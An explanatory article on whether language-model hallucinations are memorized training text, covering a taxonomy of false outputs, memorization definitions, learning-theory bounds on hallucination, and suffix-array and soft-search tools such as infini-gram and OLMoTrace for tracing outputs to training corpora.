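# When AI fabrications are memorized training data

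## What it means for a made-up answer to be copied

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, which suggests that the model made them up, but some match text in its training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, asked models for short Python programs and checked whether each package (a bundle of ready-made code) that the programs imported was listed in the Python Package Index, the language's public catalogue. One model, OLMo, imported a package named `your_project_directory`, which is not in the catalogue. The name does appear in Dolma, the text collection OLMo was trained on, most likely as a placeholder for the reader's own folder.

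Whether an output is false and whether it came from the training text are separate questions, so four combinations are possible.

| | Copied from training text | Not copied |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that began as a scanning error | An account of a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche's birth |
| True | "thank you very much", as the end of the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel | The correct expansion of a medical abbreviation, matching a document that the model had not yet reached in its training |

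A hallucination, in the broadest sense, is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its input, whatever caused it, so both false examples qualify. The Nietzsche prompt is one of 1,500 that Ravichander and colleagues wrote about people whose lives never overlapped. Both true examples come from a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab. Copying is not a fault in the Harry Potter case, since anyone who asks for that line wants it word for word. The medical case is a warning that an output can match a document exactly without having come from it.

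### How a model learns and generates text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Its training corpus is all the text, audio or images that developers use to adjust them. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the next step with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". For each position in the line, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "people" becomes a little more probable after "There are few". Another book in the corpus may continue the same words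 with "sights", and training on it makes "sights" a little more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights encode grammar, many facts and the exact wording of some passages.

Generation uses the same predictions. The model computes probabilities for the next token after the user's prompt, and the system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, but most deployed systems draw at random from the likely ones. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. No step looks the sentence up in the training corpus either, because the system no longer has the corpus, only the weights.

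A passage is memorized when the model keeps giving a high probability to each next word in it. The Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 model on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent and every later word more than 90 percent. When the model has not memorized a passage, it still produces a plausible next token at each step, so a copied answer and an invented one can look alike.

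Systems that search the web before answering paste the pages they find into the prompt, so a sentence copied from one of those pages is no evidence of what the weights contain.

### Four origins of a false output

A *copied falsehood* is a false statement that the model reproduces from training text in which it was already false. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" is a clear example. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in a scientific paper in 2022, and a fellow investigator guessed that it came from faulty digitization of a two-column article from 1959. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found two scanned papers from the 1950s in which "vegetative" in one column had run into "electron" in the next. They then gave snippets of those papers to several models. GPT-3 consistently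 continued with the nonsense term, and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. They compared public information about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not released its training data.

A *misplaced copy* is training text that was correct in its original context but is wrong where the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues read documents containing some of the "made-up" packages and found that several were local imports, meaning files inside one programmer's own project, so the import line works only in that project. Their classification groups misplaced copies with copied falsehoods as Type B errors. A copy can also be misplaced because it is out of date. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the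 example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024, when they wrote the example, the correct answer was Paris.

In *recombination*, a model assembles an output from training fragments that never appeared together. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and received a well-formed reference to an article that does not exist. Two of the author names match one real publication, the first words of the title match another, and the journal is real. He found no match for the rest of the title or for the volume and page numbers. Niimi had no access to GPT-4.1's training data, so he identified the pieces from the published literature, which is weaker evidence than finding them in the training data.

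The remaining origin is *invention*, in which the specific content of an output has no source in the training corpus. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore they made up, to which a model replies with praise for its unique collections. Invention is the hardest of the four origins to prove because it requires showing that no source exists in the corpus, which is possible only if the corpus can be searched.

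These labels fit single claims better than whole answers. Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Of these, 15 were entirely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 pointed to a real paper but had at least one wrong detail. One of the 68 had a real title but false co-authors, journal and page numbers, so it makes little sense to ask whether the reference as a whole was copied.

### What counts as memorization

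A model has memorized a piece of training text if it can reproduce it exactly or nearly so. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten technical definitions, most of which build on one test. The tester prompts the model with the first part of a passage from the training corpus and compares its output with the real continuation. If the two match token for token, the passage counts as *verbatim* memorized.

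A single yes or no hides a good deal. The probability that a model generates a continuation y after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × P(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) × …

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, computed how likely an early Llama model with 13 billion weights was to reproduce a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven tries. The model's single most probable output differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so a greedy test for exact matches would have recorded no memorization. *Near-verbatim* definitions avoid this problem by accepting any continuation within a set number of token insertions, deletions or substitutions. Three such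 continuations, including the exact one, had a combined probability of 0.3579.

*Extractable* memorization originally meant that someone without access to the corpus could construct a prompt that makes the model output the training text. Extraction is the act of doing so. Both terms assume that a model that reproduces a passage has memorized it, but the medical example challenges that assumption. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab prompted Pythia, an open model, with part of a list of liver-test abbreviations, and it continued with a sequence that occurs exactly once in its corpus. A copy of the model saved before training had reached that sequence produced the same words. Presumably it had learned the abbreviations, and the usual order of such lists, from other documents. Identifying memorization therefore requires answering a counterfactual question, whether the model would have produced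 the text without having trained on it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, address that question by comparing how well a model completes training passages and similar passages it cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its data ended. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 correctly produced 7.54 percent of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones. Predictability alone would thus account for roughly 24 percent of the apparent extractions. Cooper and colleagues would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes such a comparison and that the model is nearly certain to output within a realistic number of attempts. A passage that fails the comparison may still be memorized, but the test provides no evidence that it is.

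Many fabrications, such as package names and job titles, are only a few tokens long, which makes it hard to tell whether a model copied them. `your_project_directory` appears in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, but it is also a typical programmer's placeholder, and a model could plausibly assemble it from habit without drawing on any one source. Finding the string in Dolma therefore shows only that copying was possible. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is much stronger evidence of copying, since hardly anything except exposure to the error would make those words likely.

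### Two meanings of "hallucination"

In everyday use, a hallucination is a false statement, and much of the research uses the word in the same way. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define it as content that is factually incorrect, contradictory or fabricated. A narrower definition comes from work on machine translation and summarization, where a hallucination was output that departed from the source document. An "extrinsic" hallucination was a statement that the source could not confirm, though it might well be true.

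Chatbots often answer without a source document, so a definition of hallucination needs some other source to compare the answer with. Bang and colleagues use the training data. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output "not consistent with the training data", and accept that a false statement is not a hallucination if any part of the corpus supports it. They class the Tokyo answer as a failure of factuality, which they treat as a separate problem with separate remedies. By the same rule, "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a hallucination, assuming it was in the corpus. Ravichander and colleagues judge most open-ended answers against outside references, so by their standard both are hallucinations. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, combines the two standards in the phrase "inconsistent with training data or reality", which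 does not distinguish a copied falsehood from an invented one.

There is a good argument for the narrower definition, since a model has only to stay within its training data and researchers don't have to settle every disputed fact about the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction in its tests. But few outsiders can check an answer against a commercial model's corpus. Bang and colleagues drew their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models had trained on it, and asked about nonexistent things, assuming that no corpus mentions them. A model that answered a Wikipedia question with a falsehood from another website would presumably lose marks, even though it had not hallucinated by their definition.

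Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to resolve the dispute by making the standard explicit. An evaluator first names a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. In their example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. That reply is an error in summarization, because it contradicts the source, but a correct answer in general question answering. The definition works well for the Tokyo answer but less well for Storyhouse. If the reference is a corpus that never mentions the shop, claims about it count as "unknown" rather than false, unless the evaluator adds a rule that whatever the corpus omits does not exist.

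The split between research fields adds to the confusion because researchers in each can classify the same output differently. A hallucination researcher who looks up "vegetative electron microscopy" finds no such technique and records an error, while a memorization researcher finds the phrase in web text and records a reproduction. Since neither does the other's check, a rate from either field is of little use for estimating how many false outputs were copies.

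### Why the origin matters

Copyright is one reason it matters whether a made-up answer was copied. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" of it under United States law, even if no user ever extracts the text. Google, however, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. If the model invented the answer, there is no original work for anyone to claim. Cooper and Grimmelmann also require a "substantial portion" of the work, and a single false phrase would rarely qualify.

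Even a few tokens of copied personal data can do harm. A telephone number copied from the training data exposes the person who gave it out and shows that the model can disclose that person's data again. An invented number belongs to a real person only by chance.

Invented and copied answers differ most in their remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is uncertain should help against invention, but it may do little against a copied falsehood, which can be the most probable continuation. In one test of GPT-3.5 by Snoswell and colleagues, "vegetative electron microscopy" was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The phrase could be filtered out of the training data, but they point out that this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. For a misplaced copy, there may be no error in the data to remove, because the programmer's import line was correct in the project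 it came from.

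## What learning theory predicts about copying and inventing

Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from samples, roughly predicts when a model will copy and when it will invent. The prediction depends mainly on how often a fact appears in the training corpus and whether it follows a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written that down. No rule links a name to a birthday, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. They proved that a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods about them, at a rate that anyone with the corpus can estimate by counting.

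### Counting the facts that appear once

Suppose a corpus states a birthday ten times. Five of the statements give Albert Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other three are about three people who are each mentioned only once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. It is roughly the share of statements that have appeared only once, which here is three in ten.

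A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, because miscalibrated probabilities make its predictions worse. A calibrated model of this small corpus therefore gives about 30 percent of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. For each of these people, the model cannot tell the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that 30 percent goes to wrong dates.

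Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures miscalibration. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N.

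If the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear only once, then s is 0.20, 2/E is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the term with the logarithm is about 0.015. The model must be wrong on at least 18 percent of birthday questions, minus δ. With only 10,000 statements and the same s, the logarithm term grows to 0.90, and the bound is negative and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would err at most about 20.1 percent of the time in the larger example, so no general proof could raise the bound by much.

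The errors are about people the corpus never mentions. To show that their bound was tight, Kalai and Vempala built an algorithm that memorizes every fact in the corpus, including those that appear once, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the statements it has not seen. A model could thus recall every once-seen birthday perfectly and still hallucinate at the predicted rate. The proof uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how much lies outside the corpus.

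### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They also assume that the training text contains no errors.

Under that last assumption, the corpus contains only truths, so no false output can be a copied falsehood. The theorem therefore describes invention, in a loose sense that includes recombination. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, one of its wrong answers was "01-01". That date must appear many times in its corpus next to other names, and only the pairing was new. Real corpora do contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push the error rate above the bound. They discuss such errors under the heading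 "garbage in, garbage out" but offer no formula, so the theory gives no estimate of how many copied falsehoods occur in addition to the inventions.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this framework leaves out copying entirely. They measure innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its corpus. A model with no innovation never hallucinates, and a model with any innovation almost certainly does, even if it is badly calibrated. But the framework counts as fact anything the source of the corpus could produce, so a model that repeated "vegetative electron microscopy" from a web page would not be counted as hallucinating.

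The easiest assumption to doubt is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that if it held, no model could discover anything. They allow for a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If half of these are true, a model working at the frontier makes one discovery for each hallucination. When they trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, the models gave more correct new answers if a higher share of the facts in the training data appeared only once. So an output with no source in the corpus may still be true.

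Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained models that choose each entry based only on the one before it, using 10,000 records at a time. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows the false share to rise more slowly than the once-seen share because miscalibration rose too. These models can only produce pairs of neighbouring entries that appear in the training records, so every false record was a recombination of pairs from real ones.

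Made-up references are a common kind of hallucination that does not fit the theory well. Most published papers appear many times in a large corpus, in bibliographies, indexes and their authors' CVs. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references, and suggest that models that do so may lack the capacity to store them all.

### Why rare cases may need memorizing

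Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, reached a different conclusion about items that appear once. He studied classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to examples such as photographs. He turns the counterfactual test for memorization into a formula:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

Many categories have a long tail of rare varieties, such as unusual species photographed from odd angles. A training set will contain some varieties only once. Such an example may be an outlier that never appears again, so that memorizing it gains nothing, or it may represent a variety that appears regularly in new data. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorize them all. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 varieties and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common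 variety is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their variety, and a classifier that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. A classifier can learn the right label for a mislabelled example if many correct examples surround it. If the mislabelled example is all it has, memorizing the error is still the best policy, provided that labels are usually right. This suggests that falsehoods copied from training text should cluster around obscure subjects, where the corpus contains the error and nothing to correct it. Kalai and Vempala's argument implies that models also invent falsehoods about obscure subjects. Both can happen, since a model can memorize a claim it saw once and still guess when the corpus lacks the answer.

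Feldman's theorem is about labels, though, and a sentence leaves far more room for partial recall than a label does. The theorem also describes what a model needs for near-optimal accuracy, and a given language model may not be that accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the idea on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites work on images and language as support, but cautions that it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing may even help a model produce something new, because the model can combine rare examples it has memorized.

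### How stored items blend

Associative memories, an older family of neural networks, suggest how a model could garble something it has seen, which neither argument explains. Each stored item sits at the bottom of a valley in an "energy" landscape, and recall means starting from a partial cue and moving downhill. If two items lie close together, their valleys can merge into one with its lowest point somewhere between them, and the network then recalls a blend of the two.

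Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, compare two landscapes. The standard one has the energy

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−(β/2)‖x − ξ‖²)

where the sum runs over the stored items ξ, and a larger β makes the valleys narrower. Suppose the network stores two items on a line, at −1 and +1. With β = 4 the landscape has two low points, each within 0.001 of a stored item. With β = 1 it has a single low point at 0, and both originals are gone. Hoover and colleagues replace the exponential with max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − ξ‖²), which falls to exactly zero a short distance from each item. With β = 1, this landscape has three equally deep low points, at −1, 0 and +1. A blend can therefore exist alongside perfect memories of both its parents, and finding one in a model's output does not show that the model has lost the originals.

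This would help explain the false references, since the literature contains many similar references. The reference that GPT-4.1 pieced together for Niimi looks like such a blend. But the comparison with language models is only an analogy. This type of associative memory stores each item as a separate point, while a language model spreads its whole corpus over shared weights. Hoover and colleagues also tested their method on images.

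### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of data could prevent hallucination. In 2024 Xu and colleagues used a diagonal argument, which goes through every possible language model and defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability of coming up. If each whole number is half as likely to come up as the one before, all the numbers from 20 upwards together have a probability of about one in a million.

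Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, given enough correct training examples, a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired. Their proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question with its answer, looks up each new question in the list, and returns a blank if it finds nothing. It avoids hallucination purely by copying, and it works only once the corpus contains nearly every question people are likely to ask. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula calls for more than 10³⁰ examples. They acknowledge that this number is huge and say that realistic assumptions about language would reduce it.

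This does rule out the diagonal argument as an explanation for everyday errors. It is consistent with the singleton bound, which would fall to nearly zero because almost no likely question would appear just once in a corpus that large. In real corpora, the share of items that appear once may never fall that low. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data this share stays constant, however large the dataset grows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) estimates that the weight of once-seen tokens should shrink more slowly in Wikipedia text and stories than in programming-contest code.

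Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their bound applies to calibrated *base models*, which have had only next-token training. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never errs, and the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can reduce both hallucination and calibration. A system that has to keep producing new sentences has fewer ways to avoid hallucinating. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for any chosen hallucination rate, there are families of languages that no algorithm can generate with a lower rate. English need not behave like these families.

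### What would contradict the prediction

Together, these arguments suggest that a model will recall frequent text and invent or blend where its training text is rare or missing. But Feldman's result implies that a good learner should also recall some text it saw only once.

The singleton bound is a minimum error rate, so a high error rate is consistent with it. A calibrated base model trained on error-free text would contradict the bound if it got far fewer arbitrary facts wrong than the singleton rate requires. Since the theorem is proved, such a result would mean that one of its assumptions had failed, most likely because the facts followed a pattern.

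The broader prediction is easier to refute. It would be wrong if accuracy on arbitrary facts did not improve with how often they appear in the corpus. References are a convenient test because citation counts can stand in for frequency. The prediction would also be wrong if most false statements about obscure subjects matched a source word for word and disappeared when researchers retrained the model without that source. If interference causes blending, the fragments in a false reference should come from similar papers, so a reference pieced together from unrelated fields would be evidence against interference.

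There is evidence that frequency in the training text can cause errors as well as prevent them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, a model must say whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Einstein or Enrico Fermi, and it may still answer Einstein. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent depending on the model and its settings. Many of the models that chose wrongly gave the right answer when asked about the deciding fact by itself, so lack of knowledge does not explain their errors. Hu and colleagues think the models reproduced associations that are very common in the training text, even where they did not fit. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not count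 anything in a corpus.

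## How an output is searched for in the training text

Anyone with a model's training corpus can check whether an output appears in it, but a modern corpus is too large to read through for every phrase. The training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Researchers therefore build an index once and search that instead. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for counting features such as duplicates and common phrases, and for searching the corpus with Elasticsearch, a widely used program. Elasticsearch keeps a list of the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. This works well for finding documents about a subject, but a suffix array makes it easier to find the longest piece of an answer that occurs word for word in the corpus.

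### The suffix array

A suffix is the text from any one position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus is two documents, "Curie discovered radium in Paris" and "Fermi built reactors in Chicago", with the words numbered from 1 to 10. The sorted suffixes look like this, if each one stops at the end of its document:

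| Starting position | Text from there on |
|---|---|
| 7 | built reactors in Chicago |
| 10 | Chicago |
| 1 | Curie discovered radium in Paris |
| 2 | discovered radium in Paris |
| 6 | Fermi built reactors in Chicago |
| 9 | in Chicago |
| 4 | in Paris |
| 5 | Paris |
| 3 | radium in Paris |
| 8 | reactors in Chicago |

The array consists only of the numbers on the left, and a program reads the words from the corpus when it needs them. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, as the two entries beginning with "in" are here, so the program can count a phrase by finding its first and last entries. To find an entry, it compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the one it is looking for, and repeats. With 500 billion tokens, each search takes about 40 comparisons.

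*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with about 5 trillion tokens in total. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and counting a phrase of any length in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The older method stored a table of all short phrases with their counts. For the same corpus, a table of five-token phrases would fill 28 terabytes and could not be used to count longer phrases.

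### Finding the longest match

Suppose a model trained on the two-document corpus falsely answers "Curie discovered radium in Chicago". To find the longest match from the first word, a program could look up "Curie", then "Curie discovered", and so on until it found nothing. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single lookup of the whole answer is enough. The answer is not in the list, but the search ends where it would belong, between "Chicago" and "Curie discovered radium in Paris". Because the list is alphabetical, one of these two neighbours must share at least as many opening words with the answer as any other entry does. "Chicago" shares none and the other neighbour shares four, so the longest match is "Curie discovered radium in".

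The program repeats the lookup from each later word and finds "discovered radium in", "radium in", "in Chicago" and "Chicago". It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. This leaves two *maximal spans*, "Curie discovered radium in" and "in Chicago".

Every word of the false answer is in the corpus, but no single match covers the whole claim, which is what recombination would produce. If a document contained the whole false sentence, one match would cover it, and the answer might be a copied falsehood. A misplaced copy would also match in full, and someone would have to read the document to see that the text was correct in its original context.

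### OLMoTrace's five steps

OLMoTrace runs this search on answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo chat models and shows users the matching documents. It first finds the maximal spans, with the added rules that a span may not extend past the end of a sentence or begin or end mid-word.

OLMoTrace then filters the spans, since most of them are ordinary phrases. It scores each span by its *span unigram probability*, the product of the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. In the tiny corpus of 10 words, "in" appears twice and every other word appears once. "Curie discovered radium in" scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, and "in Chicago" scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Long spans and spans with rare words score lowest. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up, so from the five-word answer it would keep only "Curie discovered radium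 in". An earlier version kept the longest spans. When Liu and colleagues switched to the new filter, the share of top-ranked documents that GPT-4o rated relevant rose from 57.1 to 64.3 percent.

In the third step, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining span, picking at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, as well as excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer.

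The merging can mislead users by joining spans into text that no document contains. In a longer response, both spans about Curie might survive the filter, and OLMoTrace would then highlight "Curie discovered radium in Chicago" as one piece. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out this flaw in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* Their open-source version, SimpleTrace, merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. Anyone using OLMoTrace to trace a false claim should open the documents, because an unbroken highlight does not guarantee that any of them contains the claim.

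Liu and colleagues timed OLMoTrace on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. Reading from disk takes most of that time. The developers split the index into 12 parts, and for every token of the response, OLMoTrace makes about 40 comparisons in each part. Each comparison requires two disk reads, for a total of about 960 reads per token.

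### Matches that arise by chance

In a large enough corpus, a short span may turn up whether or not the model copied it. If tokens occurred independently of one another, the expected number of chance matches would be

expected matches = N × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

where N is the number of tokens in the corpus and each f is the frequency of one token in the span. The product of the frequencies is the span unigram probability, so OLMoTrace's filter in effect keeps the spans with the fewest expected chance matches.

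If each token in a six-token span makes up 1 in 100 tokens of the corpus, the product of the frequencies is one in a trillion, so a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens should contain about 4.6 matches by chance. If each token makes up only 1 in 1,000, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.0000046. A span of only four of these rarer tokens would again have about 4.6. Only very common tokens, such as "the" and "of", are as frequent as 1 in 100, so by this formula most six-token matches would be good evidence of copying.

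However, the formula gives too low a number because words in real language are not independent. After "in the middle", the next word is very often "of". Suppose each of six tokens makes up 1 in 1,000 of the corpus, but each is followed by the next one time in ten. The span's probability is then 1/1,000 × (1/10)⁵, or one in 100 million, and the corpus should contain about 46,000 copies, ten billion times as many as the independence formula predicts.

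Measurements on human writing confirm that six-token matches are common. Liu and colleagues used infini-gram to compare text held out from the Pile, an open corpus, with the remaining 360 billion tokens. At a typical position in the held-out text, the six tokens just before it also occurred together in the corpus. The average match was about eight tokens. These figures may be somewhat high because the held-out text seems to include duplicates of training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that a quarter of the Pile's held-out documents share a run of at least 50 tokens with its training set. The infini-gram team removed the worst overlaps before measuring, but some may have remained.

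To avoid this problem, Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific texts written after the Pile was complete. The average match was 4.74 tokens long, and about 2 percent of ten-token runs occurred in the Pile. Barmina and colleagues found matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens in sentences that did not appear whole in their corpora. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) treats six tokens as long enough to avoid random matches, which is probably too optimistic given these results. Its prompts came from technical fields such as genetics and nuclear physics, where random matches may be less common because the words are rarer.

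Much longer matches are stronger evidence of memorization. In the comparison by Cooper and colleagues, false positives nearly disappeared when the endings were 50 tokens long instead of ten. OLMo 2 completed 0.74 percent of the endings from its training data but only one of 5,000 thought to be unseen, and that one turned out to be in the training data too.

A package name or a date can never reach 50 tokens, though, so evidence of copying has to come from the string's rarity or from a comparison with similar strings. To judge the match for `your_project_directory`, for example, a researcher could search Dolma for other placeholder names that a programmer might write but that the model did not produce. If most of those names also appear in Dolma, the match is little evidence that the model copied the name.

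### What exact search misses

An exact search can miss a source that differs by a single letter. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist" in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The same corpus contains "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times.

Some misses come from the index itself. Infini-gram and OLMoTrace store tokens as numbers, and different models split the same words into different tokens. Wuhrmann and colleagues studied outputs from Pythia but used an index built for Llama 2's tokens, and they warn that some spans may have gone unmatched even though the text was in the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, avoid this by indexing the raw bytes of the text. Their compressed version of the suffix array takes up 44 percent as much space as the corpus, and they used it to index 46 terabytes. Searches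 are slower, though, and counting a 1,000-byte string can take 25 seconds.

*Soft search* accepts words that are similar to those in the query. Yoneda and colleagues represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", their program lists the words similar to "olympics" and drops any that the corpus does not contain. It then adds words similar to "gold" to each remaining word, drops the phrases that do not occur in the corpus, and does the same for "medal". This pruning keeps the number of combinations from multiplying with every word, and 95 percent of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program can also skip or insert words, which slightly lowers the similarity score.

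Yoneda and colleagues tested how much soft search adds by searching the corpus for 2,564 questions from tests of AI models. Exact search flagged 338 as present, and soft search flagged another 36. They inspected those 36 by hand and found that 29 were genuine matches.

A soft match for a false statement may not contain the falsehood. The program rates "olympics silver medalist" as 84.8 percent similar to "olympics gold medalist", so if a model's output wrongly credits an athlete with a gold medal, soft search may find a page that correctly reports a silver one. The model may well have learned about the athlete from that page, but the match should not be counted as a copied falsehood. Soft search also compares one word at a time, so it fails to connect "U.S." with "United States".

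*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, suited to longer passages that have been lightly edited. The program converts overlapping runs of words into numerical fingerprints, keeps a sample of them, and looks for documents in which many of the same fingerprints occur in the same order and with similar spacing. In tests on three corpora, it almost perfectly separated passages that shared edited text with a document from passages that were merely similar in meaning. The shared text was about half a page long, so these tests show little about short fabrications. Olsen and colleagues also say that the method is not meant for heavily paraphrased or translated text. A falsehood that a model learned from a German web page and repeated in English would probably escape every method described here.

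### When the corpus is secret

Outside researchers cannot run any of these searches on training data that a company has not released. Olsen and colleagues note that commercial developers have been reluctant to disclose their training data, partly for legal reasons. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. Barmina and colleagues could study only models with fully public data, which excluded most downloadable models.

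When a model's training data isn't public, researchers often search a *proxy corpus*, a public dataset that stands in for it. A match shows that the text was public, but the model may not have been trained on it. The developer may have filtered it out, or it may have appeared online only after training ended, possibly on a page that quotes the model. If there is no match, the model may still have memorized the text, since the real corpus may include books, licensed archives or private data that the proxy lacks.

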